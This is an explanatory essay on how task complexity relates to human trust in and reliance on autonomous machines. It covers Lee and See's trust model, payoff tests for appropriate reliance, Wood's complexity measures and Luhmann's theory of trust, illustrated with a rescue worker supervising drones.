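# Task complexity and human trust in autonomous machines

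## What do trust, reliance and complexity mean?

Research on trust in machines examines when people let a machine do something for them, and whether they were right to. It belongs mostly to human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Its cases come from cockpits, ships' bridges, factories and clinics, and more recently from cars and robots that act with little supervision. People often hand work over because they can't manage the work or the situation around it alone, so complexity is a plausible cause of poor decisions about trust. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) calls complexity a critical driver of trusting decisions and holds that it can force unwise ones. Testing that claim requires separate terms for several things that everyday speech does not distinguish.

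A rescue worker is supervising four small drones over a flooded valley. Three are crossing open fields, but the fourth has reached a wooded slope and rain is coming in. She must either let it find its own way through or take the controls and leave the other three unwatched for some minutes. She is the trustor and the drone is the trustee. Her trust is what she thinks and feels about the drone's chances, and she relies on the drone if she leaves it to fly. The route has some complexity because branches, gusts and battery life affect one another. Her surroundings are also complex, with three other aircraft, a radio and changing weather. How complex she believes the situation to be is separate from both, because her screen may show only a clear strip of sky. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) describes a study of people in a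 similar position, which checked, among other things, whether they noticed when a drone reported mist that was not there.

The drone on the slope is autonomous rather than merely automated, though the line between them is blurred. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, which includes a device that holds a set height. A machine is more autonomous the more it decides without consulting anyone, in conditions nobody specified beforehand. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, follows an older scheme with four stages (gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and acting on it), and a machine may do more or less of each without consulting a person. Aircraft are becoming more autonomous on this scale. *Flight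 Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) contrasts "dumb and dutiful" autopilots with a system that can take a two-seat aeroplane from gate to gate while a safety pilot watches. The trustor has to predict whether a height-holding device will work, and with the drone she also has to predict what it will choose.

### Trust and reliance

For Lee and See, trust is an attitude. A person who trusts an agent expects it to help her get what she wants, although she can't be sure that it will and could be worse off if it doesn't. A supervisor who knew for certain that a drone would complete its mission, or who would lose nothing if it crashed, could use it without trusting it.

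Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences. Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is an attitude in this model. It shapes the intention to rely on a machine, along with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the machine. Lack of time or a botched set-up can still prevent the operator from acting on that intention. One operator may trust an autopilot fully but have no time to switch it on, while another switches it on without much faith in it because she is busy with other tasks. A researcher who defines trust as the act of relying will record the second operator as trusting more, and will wrongly conclude that busy people trust machines.

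*A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for the machine at any moment is trust minus self-confidence, or P = T − SC. If a task becomes harder and self-confidence falls, preference for the machine rises even though trust has not changed.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) examines how far trust, an attitude, and reliance, an act, differ in practice. The study recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Each participant judged 15 real student records and predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on 11 of the 15. About half saw the advice at once, while the others first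 committed to an answer of their own. Within each group, about half also saw an explanation of the advice. Participants did not learn which answers were correct during the task, and they completed a trust questionnaire at the end.

Spillner and colleagues then compared the questionnaire with two measures of behaviour. The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that matched the AI's, and the switch rate is how often people who had answered first changed their minds when the AI disagreed. Reported trust correlated weakly with both, at r = .25 (95% confidence intervals .14 to .35 for agreement and .09 to .39 for switching), which means that it shared about 6 per cent of its variation with each. The agreement rate alone is weak evidence of reliance, since a person who would have given the same answer anyway agrees without relying on the AI. The switch rate avoids that problem, so finding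 the same correlation there strengthens the result. Some of the weakness may still be noise, because each person's switch rate rests on only those of the 15 cases where they and the AI disagreed, and the stakes were imaginary. However, participants who rated their own knowledge of the subject as low reported less trust in the AI but followed it just as often, which also suggests that trust and behaviour are only weakly linked.

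A drone game produced a similar gap. In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019), 400 people decided, over a series of search missions, whether to let a drone pick its own site or give up 3 points to choose the site themselves. Half believed that another player made the drone's choices and half that a robot did, though the same software ran both. Those who believed in the human player reported significantly more trust but did not delegate significantly more often. Among those who believed they had a robot, a model that included overall trust, what they thought the drone could do and how willing they thought it was to take risks predicted delegation much better than overall trust alone.

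Trust and reliance generally rise together, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite work in which the link between them grew stronger as combat systems became more complex and situations more novel. The two are still distinct, so a result about one cannot be treated as a result about the other.

Calibration is the fit between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See give examples of poor calibration in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied too much on an automated navigation system and failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills relied too little on automation, refusing controllers that would have helped them.

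### Complexity and the things people mistake for it

Task complexity is how many parts a task has, how those parts depend on one another and how they change. Researchers have proposed several formal measures of it. Difficulty is how likely a particular person or machine is to fail at the task. Uncertainty is what the trustor does not know about the current situation or its outcome. Workload is the share of her mental capacity that her tasks take up at a given moment. Risk is what she stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it.

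Complex tasks are often difficult, but they don't have to be. Threading a needle is difficult but has hardly any parts, while a long tax return has many parts but a good accountant seldom fails at one. Difficulty also depends heavily on who does the task. Xie and colleagues compared two drones in the same weather conditions. The more capable drone succeeded on every mission in clear weather, 83 per cent in rain and 66 per cent in a thunderstorm. The less capable one succeeded on 66 per cent in clear weather and failed every mission in rain or a thunderstorm.

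Studies often vary one of these five and report on another. Ingram reviews task difficulty and risk under a single heading, which includes an experiment that changed how much money participants lost by failing and one that told them some trials were harder. Both are relevant to how situations affect reliance, but neither necessarily changed the number of parts in the task. Giving a supervisor four drones instead of one makes her surroundings more complex and almost certainly increases her workload. If her reliance then increases, the experiment can't separate the effect of complexity from that of workload.

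### When reliance is appropriate

Researchers often judge reliance by its results. People rely appropriately when they accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, uses definitions of this sort. They are easy to apply in an experiment where someone knows the correct answers, but the supervisor in the valley has to choose before she knows whether the advice is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person defers to a machine whose expected performance is better than her own.

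Expected performance has to include what the errors cost. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build the cost in by scoring every decision in payoffs. For a choice like the supervisor's, the test is this: rely when the expected payoff of leaving the task to the machine is higher than that of the best available alternative. With *p* for the chance of success, *G* for the value of success, *C* for the cost of failure, and subscripts *M* for the machine and *A* for the alternative, she should rely when

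*p*<sub>M</sub>*G* − (1 − *p*<sub>M</sub>)*C*<sub>M</sub> > *p*<sub>A</sub>*G* − (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*C*<sub>A</sub>.

If the drone's failures and the supervisor's are equally bad, she should rely on the drone only when it is more likely to succeed than she is, but often one's failures are worse than the other's. Suppose a success is worth 10 points. The drone succeeds nine times in ten, but when it fails it hits a power line, which loses 50 points. The supervisor succeeds eight times in ten, and when she fails the drone lands in the wrong field, which loses 5. On average, relying on the drone is worth 9 − 5 = 4 points and flying it herself is worth 8 − 1 = 7, so she should fly it herself even though the drone is more likely to succeed.

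Guo and colleagues also distinguish relying on a machine at the wrong rate from relying on it on the wrong occasions. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the machine when the two disagree, and the appropriate level as that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and maximises expected payoff. A person can rely at the appropriate rate and still choose the wrong occasions, for example by letting the machine fly over open fields, where she flies better than it does, and flying through the woods herself, where she flies worse. Let *R* be the ideal payoff, *R*<sub>m</sub> the best payoff possible at her actual rate, *B* the payoff she got, and Δ the gap between *R* and the payoff from always following whichever party is better overall. Then (*R* − *R*<sub>m</sub>)/Δ measures the loss from the wrong rate and (*R*<sub>m</sub> − *B*)/Δ the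 loss from poor discrimination. This distinction explains why human-AI teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to rely on it too little, even though most of their loss, when researchers grade by outcome, comes from accepting bad advice, which the researchers count as relying too much.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* holds that people who follow an accurate system in everything are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. On the payoff test, however, blanket compliance can be appropriate if the machine is better on average and the person cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Spillner and colleagues' figures lend this some support. Their AI was right 73 per cent of the time, participants who answered first were right 67 per cent of the time before seeing its advice, and final accuracy across the study was 73 per cent. A participant who accepted every suggestion unread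 would therefore have done as well as the average participant. The paper's objection still holds where conditions change, because people who comply out of habit may not notice when the machine stops being more accurate than they are.

### Unwise trusting decisions

An unwise trusting decision is a decision to rely that has a worse expected outcome than one the person could have made with an accurate view of the task or a lighter load. A bad outcome does not make a decision unwise. Suppose the drone in Xie and colleagues' game heads for a stormy site worth 10 points, and the player could give up 3 points to send it to a clear site worth 6. If the drone is the capable one, leaving it alone is worth 6.6 points on average and overriding it is worth 3. Leaving it alone is therefore the right decision, even though the flight will fail about one time in three.

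Suppose the same player now has the less capable drone but mistakes it for the capable one. She leaves it alone and gets nothing, because it never succeeds in a storm. Overriding it would have earned her about 1 point on average (two-thirds of 6, minus the 3 points deducted for overriding). She decided unwisely because she misjudged the machine, and better information would have corrected her decision. Misjudging the task, such as mistaking a thunderstorm for a shower, is just as harmful.

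Overload can also lead a person to rely on a machine unwisely, even when she understands the situation correctly. The supervisor in the valley may know that her drone flies badly among wet trees. But with three others to watch, one of them near a road, letting it fly on its own may be her best remaining option. Ingram, citing a 2004 study by Biros and colleagues, notes that people with a heavier workload may be more likely to use a system even when they do not trust it. More information about the drone would not help the supervisor, but she would have taken the controls if it were the only one she had to watch.

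She chose the best alternative available to her, so the decision passes the payoff test. It is still unwise compared with what she would have done under a lighter load, though the blame may well lie with whoever gave her four drones. If she would have left the drone alone even with nothing else to do, her load did not force the decision, however busy she was.

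## How is the complexity of a task measured?

To test whether complexity affects how the supervisor in the valley relies on her drones, a researcher has to say how much more complex her job is with four of them than with one, and in what way. Many attempts to measure this go back to *Task complexity* (Wood, 1986), which sets out a general model of tasks. In this model, every task has products, which are what the task yields, such as a searched slope; acts, which are what someone has to do to yield them, such as steering round a tree; and information cues, which are the facts that person uses, such as a battery reading.

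### Wood's three dimensions

Wood derives three dimensions of complexity from this model. Component complexity is how many distinct acts a task requires and how many distinct cues the person has to process. Coordinative complexity is how far the acts depend on one another. Goh and Pentland (2018), in *Towards a dynamic theory of enacted complexity*, describe it as the number of precedence relationships, each of which is a case where one act has to come before another. Dynamic complexity is how much the other two change between one time and another. Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, give the formula for the whole:

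*TC*<sub>total</sub> = α*TC*<sub>component</sub> + β*TC*<sub>coordinative</sub> + γ*TC*<sub>dynamic</sub>

*TC* stands for task complexity, and the weights α, β and γ set how much each dimension counts. Salimzadeh and colleagues find it unclear how the dimensions relate, so they keep the three scores separate. Wood offers various indexes for the dimensions, and later researchers have simplified them in different ways. To measure component complexity, for example, Goh and Pentland count acts, while Salimzadeh and colleagues count cues.

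### A worked example

A traveller is planning a rail holiday with stops in three towns, on dates she has already settled. For each town she books a train and then a room, because some hotels won't check her in if she arrives late. She looks at two cues for each train (departure time and fare) and two for each room (price and location). Leaving out the journey home, she has 3 × 2 = 6 acts to perform and 3 × 4 = 12 cues to process. She has to book each town's train before its room, which makes 3 precedence relationships, and nothing she books for one town affects another.

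Her next holiday has six stops and no set dates. Rooms are scarce, so the nights available in one town determine the day she takes the train to the next. The task now has 12 acts and 24 cues. Each of the six train bookings still precedes a room booking, and each of the first five room bookings also precedes the next train booking, so there are 6 + 5 = 11 precedence relationships.

If nothing changes while she plans, both trips have a dynamic complexity of zero. But suppose the railway cancels her train to the second town after she has booked everything, and the next one runs a day later. On the short trip, she books another train, changes one room, and still leaves for the third town as planned. On the long trip, the delay pushes back every later booking, so she has to redo two bookings for each of five towns. Salimzadeh and colleagues count such extra steps as dynamic complexity, which gives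 2 for the short trip and 10 for the long one.

| | Three stops, separate bookings | Six stops, linked bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Component: distinct acts | 6 | 12 |
| Component: distinct cues | 12 | 24 |
| Coordinative: precedence relationships | 3 | 11 |
| Dynamic: extra acts after the cancellation | 2 | 10 |

The long trip has twice the component complexity of the short one, nearly four times the coordinative complexity and five times the dynamic complexity. Its overall complexity could be anywhere from two to five times that of the short trip, depending on the weights in the formula. The difference in component complexity also depends on a judgement about which acts are distinct. If booking a train is the same act wherever the train goes, both trips consist of two distinct acts and have the same component complexity.

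The most common practice is to count acts, but a count of acts alone would miss most of the difference between these trips. Goh and Pentland cite a review by Hærem and colleagues (2015) of more than 700 studies that referred to Wood or to Donald Campbell, who published another influential account of task complexity in 1988. Only one of those studies measured all three dimensions. This matters for trust because the traveller's best reason to want help with the long trip may be that one cancellation undoes ten bookings, which a count of acts does not show.

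Hærem and colleagues propose counting paths instead, which are the different sequences of acts by which people can carry out the task. If the traveller can reach each town by train or by coach, and books in the order of travel, there are 2³ = 8 paths for three stops and 2⁶ = 64 for six. Doubling the number of stops only doubles the counts of acts and cues, but the number of paths grows exponentially. The measure also treats an act as two different acts if either of two people might perform it. Letting a supervisor take over from a machine therefore makes the task more complex by this measure, even though it gives her more control. For example, a drone's route with six legs has one path if only the drone may fly it, and 64 if either the drone or the supervisor may fly each leg.

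Counting paths suits work whose steps nobody can list in advance. Goh and Pentland applied the method to 2,428 tasks from a video game project, whose developers worked out what to do as they went along. A flood rescue is similar in that respect. But the researcher has to watch people do the work first, so the result depends partly on who those people were and how they did it.

### Bringing the person into the definition

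The counts in the table are the same whoever plans the trip. Campbell's definition, as Salimzadeh and colleagues summarise it, also doesn't depend on the ability of the person doing the task. Under it, a task is more complex if its characteristics increase the amount of information, its variety or the rate at which it changes. Campbell added features to Wood's list, such as several possible ways to finish the task, several outcomes to achieve and uncertainty about which methods lead to which outcomes. Goh and Pentland note that researchers have rarely measured these features.

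Researchers disagree about whether a measure of task complexity should take into account the person doing the task. Liu and Li (2012) found 24 distinct definitions of task complexity, some based on the structure of the task, some on the resources it demands and some on the interaction between the task and the person. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* applies the interaction view to learning, where a task's complexity depends on both the structure of the information and what the learner already has in long-term memory. Researchers can also define complexity purely by how complex the task feels to the person, and measure it by asking that person to rate it.

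These approaches can rank the same two tasks in opposite orders. Suppose a travel agent has sold the six-town trip every week for years. She knows which hotel goes with which train and remembers the whole trip as one package. The three-town trip is in a country whose railways she has never used, so she has to look up every fare and connection separately. The six-town trip is more complex on Wood's counts, with 12 acts against 6 and 11 precedence relationships against 3. But the three-town trip is more complex for her on the interaction view, though not for a customer who knows neither country.

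Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, would call this a difference in difficulty, not in complexity. People with prior knowledge can chunk cues (handle several as one), so they do better than the task's complexity would suggest. On this account, the circuit is still the more complex trip, but the agent finds it less difficult.

Keeping complexity and difficulty apart helps researchers test claims about trust. Beckmann and Goode warn that researchers can no longer distinguish the two if they decide which features make a task complex by seeing which ones go with poor performance. A finding that people hand over complex tasks would then mean little more than that people hand over tasks they do badly. Difficulty is still worth measuring, because the agent is more likely to want help with the three-town trip, and nobody could predict that from the table.

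Measures that leave the person out can also be poor. Beckmann and Goode used data from 294 university students who had tried to control four simulated systems. The students changed some variables to bring others to target values, and the variables had neutral labels so that general knowledge would not help. The systems differed in how many variables they had and how many relationships linked them, but neither number was a good indicator of complexity. The largest number of dependencies that any single output had was a more promising indicator, which fits the idea that complexity comes from cues a person has to process at the same time.

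By that standard the traveller's two trips might be equally complex. Every booking on either trip depends directly on at most one earlier booking, so she can work through even the long chain one link at a time. A fixed budget for the whole holiday would change this, because every fare and room price would then affect what she could spend on the others. The result comes from one kind of task and may not carry over to planning, but it is a reason to doubt that complexity can be measured just by adding up parts or links. An earlier study, *Determinants of the Control of Dynamic Systems* (Goode, 2011), also found that small increases in a system's complexity could push performance down to the bottom of the scale. If a few extra links can do that, a formula that adds the same amount for each link is a poor guide to when people will need help.

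### Complexity in studies of human-AI decisions

Salimzadeh and colleagues surveyed how researchers had dealt with complexity in experiments where people make decisions with help from an AI system. They searched eight conferences and journals, mostly in human-computer interaction, for work published between January 2019 and August 2022, and found 5,037 articles. They kept those with at least one such experiment whose results were assessed quantitatively. They excluded articles that reported only interviews or questionnaires and those about creative work or debugging, which left 127.

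Very few of the 127 surveyed studies considered task complexity in their experimental design, and Salimzadeh and colleagues cite only three that did. Two of these varied the number of features people could see. One found that human-AI teams did worse with more features, and the other found that people struggled to detect errors. The third compared two levels of complexity and found no effect on performance, which it attributed to learning. *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024) followed the survey with an experiment on trip planning.

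The survey also scored the tasks on Wood's dimensions. In one example, a participant predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. She sees seven facts about the defendant, plus the AI's prediction, so component complexity is 8. She makes a first judgement, reads the prediction and makes a final judgement, so coordinative complexity is 3. Nothing about the task changes as she works, so dynamic complexity is 0. The scoring rules were settled by working through 30 articles, then applied to the rest.

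Component complexity averaged 6.9 cues. The survey classed about a third of tasks as low (fewer than 5 cues), 40 per cent as medium (5 to 9) and about a quarter as high. Those boundaries come from a classic estimate of how many items people can hold in short-term memory. They tie the measure to the abilities of the person doing the task, which it was meant to exclude, since someone who can chunk cues, as the travel agent does, can cope with far more than nine.

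The coordinative scores are harder to accept as measures of complexity. The survey counts steps rather than precedence relationships, and treats each new case as a further step. An experiment in which people answered 210 questions about quality control in a glass factory therefore scored 420, even though a mistake about one glass need not affect the next. The traveller's linked bookings, where a mistake in one can spoil the rest, would score only 12. A high score may mainly reflect a long session, and according to the survey, so many cases can tire people and worsen their performance.

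Explanations also raise the scores, because participants have to process them along with the advice. In one experiment on predicting reoffending, the survey gave the task a dynamic complexity of 0 in six versions and 120 in a seventh, which used an explanation that let participants change the defendant's details and see how the prediction responded. The 120 is the number of ways to combine two or more of seven features (2⁷ − 1 − 7), though probably no participant tried them all. The decision participants had to make about the defendant was the same in every version, so the difference in scores comes from the explanation.

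The tasks rarely involved real change. Excluding outliers, 95 per cent had a dynamic complexity between 0 and 2, and most of this came from letting participants choose whether and when to see the AI's recommendation. We can learn little from such experiments about the supervisor in the valley, where the weather and drones keep changing regardless of what she chooses to look at.

### What "complex" can mean in an experiment

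Comparing simple and complex tasks from different studies is likely to mix complexity with other factors. Salimzadeh and colleagues found that more than 93 per cent of the low-complexity tasks in their survey had low stakes and needed no special knowledge, while the high-complexity tasks tended to have high stakes and require expertise. If people relied more on the AI for the high-complexity tasks, it might be because they had more to process, knew less about the subject or faced worse consequences for a mistake. Tasks matched by complexity score can still differ in stakes and required expertise. A clinical decision about a child and a prediction about nutrition had the same component complexity, yet only the clinical decision had high stakes and called for extensive training. Tasks matched by subject can still differ in complexity. The survey's examples of predicting reoffending ranged from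 8 cues to 132, though the study with 132 also included loan decisions.

Changing one thing within a single experiment is safer, as long as the report says what changed. For example, three researchers might each ask people to find stranded walkers in drone images, with software that marks likely spots. One doubles the number of images on the screen, one halves the time allowed and one adds mist. All three might call the altered version the complex task, but only the extra images give it more parts. Less time increases workload, and mist makes the walkers harder to see.

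How much people should rely on the software also differs between the experiments. The software may cope with extra images better than a person does, and a shorter deadline may hardly affect it, so people would often be wise to rely on it more in those two experiments. Mist obscures the images for the software as well, and if it loses more accuracy than people do, they should rely on it less. All three researchers could report that people relied more on the software when the task was complex, but in the experiment with mist that could be a mistake. To judge whether it was, a reader would need to know how often the person and the software each succeed alone, before and after the change.

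## Why would complexity lead people to trust at all?

It isn't obvious that complexity should lead people to trust, since someone who faces more than she can handle could instead study the problem, ask for more time or give up. The best-known argument that it does comes from a 1968 book by the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, published in English in 1979 as half of *Trust and Power*. He was writing about how people cope with one another in a society, and researchers have since applied his argument to machines.

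### Luhmann's argument

*Trust on the Line* (Keymolen, 2016), a thesis about trust and the internet, sets out the argument in detail. It starts with what Luhmann calls complexity, which is that the world always holds more possibilities than a person can examine. Part of this complexity comes from time, because many futures are possible, only one will happen, and people have to act before they know which. The rest comes from other people, who are free to act unexpectedly and whose thoughts nobody can inspect.

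No amount of evidence can settle what will happen tomorrow, so a person who waited for certainty would never act. If she trusts, she behaves "as though the future were certain" and ignores some possibilities, although they can still happen. She can then take on things she had no capacity for while she was guarding against every possibility. Luhmann therefore holds that trust reduces complexity without removing it, and that trust rests on an illusion.

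Suppose the supervisor in the valley trusts the drone on the wooded slope. It could still clip a branch, lose its radio link or drain its battery in the wind. She stops preparing for these problems and answers a call about a family on a roof, which she could not have done while watching the drone. Her trust leaves her with fewer possibilities to deal with, although the slope is as dangerous as before.

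Wood measures complexity by counting the parts of a task, regardless of who does it, while Luhmann compares the world with what a person can take in. Complexity in Luhmann's sense can therefore rise while the task stays the same, for instance because the supervisor is tired. An experiment that adds acts or cues to a task tests Luhmann's argument only if the additions are more than the participants can handle.

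### Familiarity, confidence and trust

People also get through the day without deciding to trust anyone. Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, distinguishes trust from familiarity and confidence. Familiarity is the known part of the world, which people take for granted and from which they view the unknown. Confidence is the expectation that nothing will go wrong, held without considering any alternative. Luhmann's example is a person on a Sunday walk who expects the cars to stay on the road.

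Trust involves a choice. Parents who hire a babysitter know that the evening could go badly and that they could have stayed at home. Luhmann adds that the possible harm must be greater than the benefit they seek, since otherwise they could calculate that the risk was worth taking. If the evening goes badly, the parents regret their own decision to trust, whereas a walker who had confidence in a driver and was disappointed blames the driver.

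A relationship can shift between confidence and trust. Elections can turn confidence in politicians into trust because voters choose them, but that trust turns back into confidence if voters decide that their ballots make no difference. Something similar could happen to the supervisor. While she is deciding whether to take the controls, she is in a position to trust the drone. If she becomes so busy that she no longer considers taking over, she has only confidence in it, though an observer would see her doing the same thing in both cases. Complexity might therefore turn trust into confidence, which is less deliberate.

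### A loop between trust and complexity

Trust may also create complexity. In *On Trust and Influence*, Petraki and Abbass (2014) draw from Luhmann's book a feedback loop in which people trust because society is too complex for one mind to cope with. Trust then lets them form relationships and do things they would otherwise have avoided. Those relationships and activities make society more complex, which increases the need for trust.

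This loop occurs on a small scale in the valley. A supervisor who trusts one drone has attention to spare, so her employer gives her a second. She now has to keep two aircraft apart, and she can manage them only by trusting both. By the time she has four, she can no longer watch each one closely.

Luhmann also describes the loop running the other way, as a vicious circle in which people who lose confidence in an economy stop taking risks in it, which weakens the economy and gives them less reason for confidence. His example is wealthy Brazilians who put their money into superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. The encyclopedia entry *Trust* (Frederiksen, 2017) brings out a further difficulty. Luhmann thinks trust grows out of familiarity, which people lose as society becomes more complex. Complexity would then increase the need for trust while removing some of the grounds for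 it.

Petraki and Abbass do not say which effect is stronger. They propose a game in which an investor gives points to a trustee, who may return some of them. The game measures trust by the number of points given, but it does not vary the complexity of the players' situation, so it would not test the loop.

### The claim about machines

*A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* applies this reasoning to people and machines. It puts complexity fifth in a sequence of seven factors through which trust develops.

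| Order | Factor | What it means for the trustor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliability | The trustee acts consistently and performs steadily |
| 2 | Privacy | The trustee does not misuse what it learns about her |
| 3 | Security | Information stays confidential, accurate and available |
| 4 | Safety | The conditions in which the trustee works are safe |
| 5 | Complexity | Handing the work over makes her situation simpler |
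| 6 | Risk | She accepts that the trustee may let her down |
| 7 | Free will | She decides without being forced by someone else |

Abbass, Leu and Merrick group the first four factors under technological imperfection, because no amount of money makes a system perfectly reliable, private, secure or safe. They group the last three under cognitive imperfection. Each factor depends on the ones before it. For example, a trustee that keeps secrets but performs erratically is a high risk.

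They argue that a person delegates when she needs to, and that delegating has to reduce some form of complexity. It may spare her the technical complexity of the task, relieve time pressure or reduce her mental load. They write that she trusts more as complexity increases, but that if she takes the complexity for granted, it can force her to trust unwisely.

Delegation may reduce one of these burdens and add to another. The supervisor who lets the drone fly itself no longer has to steer around trees, but she now has to check on it and be ready to step in. If she checks constantly, she keeps most of the mental load. In Luhmann's terms, she has hardly reduced complexity, because she is still preparing for everything that could go wrong.

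Abbass, Leu and Merrick do not define taking complexity for granted, but they probably mean that nobody estimates it, since they propose a software module to do so. They also do not explain how complexity would force a bad decision, though a model by the trust researcher Piotr Cofta offers one mechanism. Their own sequence of factors suggests another. If each factor depends on the earlier ones, complexity should deepen trust only in a machine that has already proved reliable and safe. A supervisor skips the first step if she gives the drone the wooded slope because she is overloaded, before she knows how it flies among trees.

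Little evidence supports the claim that complexity is a cornerstone of trust. The paper is a literature review and reports no experiment on trust. It credits the claim to earlier work by Abbass and others, including Abbass's paper with Petraki. That earlier paper takes the idea from Luhmann, who argued from theory.

### Does needing trust produce it?

Luhmann's argument explains why trust is useful, but people don't necessarily trust more when they have more need to. Distrust also simplifies choice. If the supervisor decides never to let a drone fly among trees, she no longer has to think about how it might behave there.

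Luhmann accepts that distrust also reduces complexity, but he thinks it takes more effort than trust. As Frederiksen explains, trust spares people the checking, controlling and calculating that distrust requires. This is probably the best argument for the 2016 claim. Checking takes time and attention, which an overloaded person lacks, so she may end up trusting the machine by default. Refusing to use it also takes effort, because she then has to do the work herself.

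The supervisor could also call the drone back and leave the slope unsearched, which would simplify her situation without any trust. Luhmann expects people who lack trust to withdraw in this way, like patients who put off early treatment. As work becomes more complex, some people may trust a machine more while others cut back on the work, and the argument from need gives no way to predict how many will do each.

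Other theories imply that complexity sometimes reduces trust. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, reviews the work of Morton Deutsch, a psychologist who proposed that a person makes a trusting choice when

*V*<sub>+</sub>*P*<sub>+</sub> > *V*<sub>−</sub>*P*<sub>−</sub> + *K*.

*V*<sub>+</sub> is what she stands to gain, *V*<sub>−</sub> is what she stands to lose, *P*<sub>+</sub> and *P*<sub>−</sub> are the chances she gives to each, and *K* is a security level that varies from person to person. If the drone gains 10 points for each success, loses 50 for each failure, and succeeds nine times in ten, the left side is 9 and the right side is 5 + *K*, so she trusts the drone if her *K* is below 4. If trees and wind cut its chances to eight in ten, the left side falls to 8 and the right side rises to 10 + *K*, so even someone who wants no margin of safety (*K* = 0)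 will not trust it.

In this formula, complexity can affect trust only by changing the chances, the stakes or the margin a person wants. A more complex route will often lower the machine's chances. The sociologist James Coleman, as Frederiksen summarises him, also treats trust as a bet that depends on the odds and the stakes, so the same would hold in his account.

Luhmann would object to such models because a person who could work out all the odds would not need trust. Marsh adds that weighing benefits and drawbacks can take hours, and trust lets people take some things as given. The objection is strongest when someone is overloaded. A supervisor with one drone and a weather forecast can roughly estimate its chances, and she may well trust it less as the route gets harder. With four drones, she may not have time for the estimate. If so, complexity could lower trust up to some point and raise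 it beyond that, and a study that compared only two levels of complexity might find either result.

It is also unclear whether complexity is supposed to increase trust, which is an attitude, or delegation, which is an act. Abbass, Leu and Merrick merge the two when they call trust "a form of educated delegation". In Gao and Lee's model, however, a harder task can increase delegation while trust stays the same. It is therefore more plausible that complexity increases delegation than that it increases trust.

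### From societies to machines

Some of Luhmann's theory applies to machines unchanged. The supervisor cannot examine everything that might happen to a drone, just as they could not for a human pilot. A machine that makes its own choices, as the drone does, can also add the kind of complexity that other people's freedom creates. Marsh argues that trust can apply to "inanimate others", and the theory gives no reason to disagree on this point.

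Luhmann's account of how people come to trust is harder to apply to machines. As Keymolen explains, Luhmann thinks people judge trustworthiness by what someone does freely, so an employee earns little trust by carrying out a direct order. By that standard, a drone earns no trust by following its program, and the credit belongs to whoever designed it. Even that credit may be hard to assign, since Luhmann also observes that the more causes combine in a technical process, the harder it is to say who was responsible for the result.

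Luhmann also says that people build trust gradually, starting with small risks. The supervisor could do the same by trying a drone over open fields before sending it into the woods. When a person keeps a promise, that is some evidence of good faith, which may carry over to larger matters. But a machine's success on an easy task may be very weak evidence of how it will do on a hard one. The less capable drone in Xie and colleagues' game never succeeded in rain, so a run of sunny flights would have been a bad guide to its performance there.

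Much everyday use of machines looks more like what Luhmann calls confidence in systems. Frederiksen describes systems as absorbing and hiding complexity, so that people need only consider whether the system performs. For example, four green lights on a tablet make a supervisor's job manageable, but give her little help in deciding whether the drone can handle a particular slope.

Researchers who apply this theory to machines also use an early version of it. *Trust and society*, a paper that tries to develop the theory further, notes that Luhmann became less interested in trust as he built his later theory of social systems, in which trust does not fit easily.

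### Trust or resignation

If trust involves a choice, a person with no real alternative may not be trusting. Luhmann writes that people who cannot opt out of large systems such as the economy "can only feel unhappy and complain about it". On this view, a supervisor who leaves a drone alone because she is too busy to intervene has resigned herself to it, and her behaviour is not evidence that she trusts it.

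The 2016 sequence partly supports this view, since it ends with free will. Abbass, Leu and Merrick are concerned with pressure from another actor, so complexity alone might not take away a person's freedom, but an employer who assigns four drones to one person might. In that case, their claim that complexity can force trusting decisions is in some tension with their final factor, free will, because a decision forced by someone else is not fully free.

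On Luhmann's account, a lack of good alternatives does not rule out trust, because trust depends on how a person sees her situation. A sick person may have no sensible alternative to seeing a doctor, yet still regard the visit as her own risky choice, in which case she trusts the doctor. If she regards the visit as unavoidable, she merely has confidence in the medical system.

Deutsch goes further and lists despair among the circumstances in which people make trusting choices, although he focuses on trust that comes from confidence in a good outcome. He uses the story of the lady or the tiger, which Marsh retells. A king throws his daughter's suitor into a pit with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a beautiful woman. The suitor sees the princess point to one of the doors. If he stays where he is, he faces certain execution.

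The suitor has to open a door, but he can choose which one. If he opens the one the princess points to, he trusts her, even though he is desperate. Similarly, the supervisor cannot watch four drones at once, but she can choose which to leave alone. If she picks the one she thinks flies best, her choice reflects trust, even though her workload forced her to choose. If she thinks badly of all four and leaves whichever is furthest from the road, her choice is better described as resignation.

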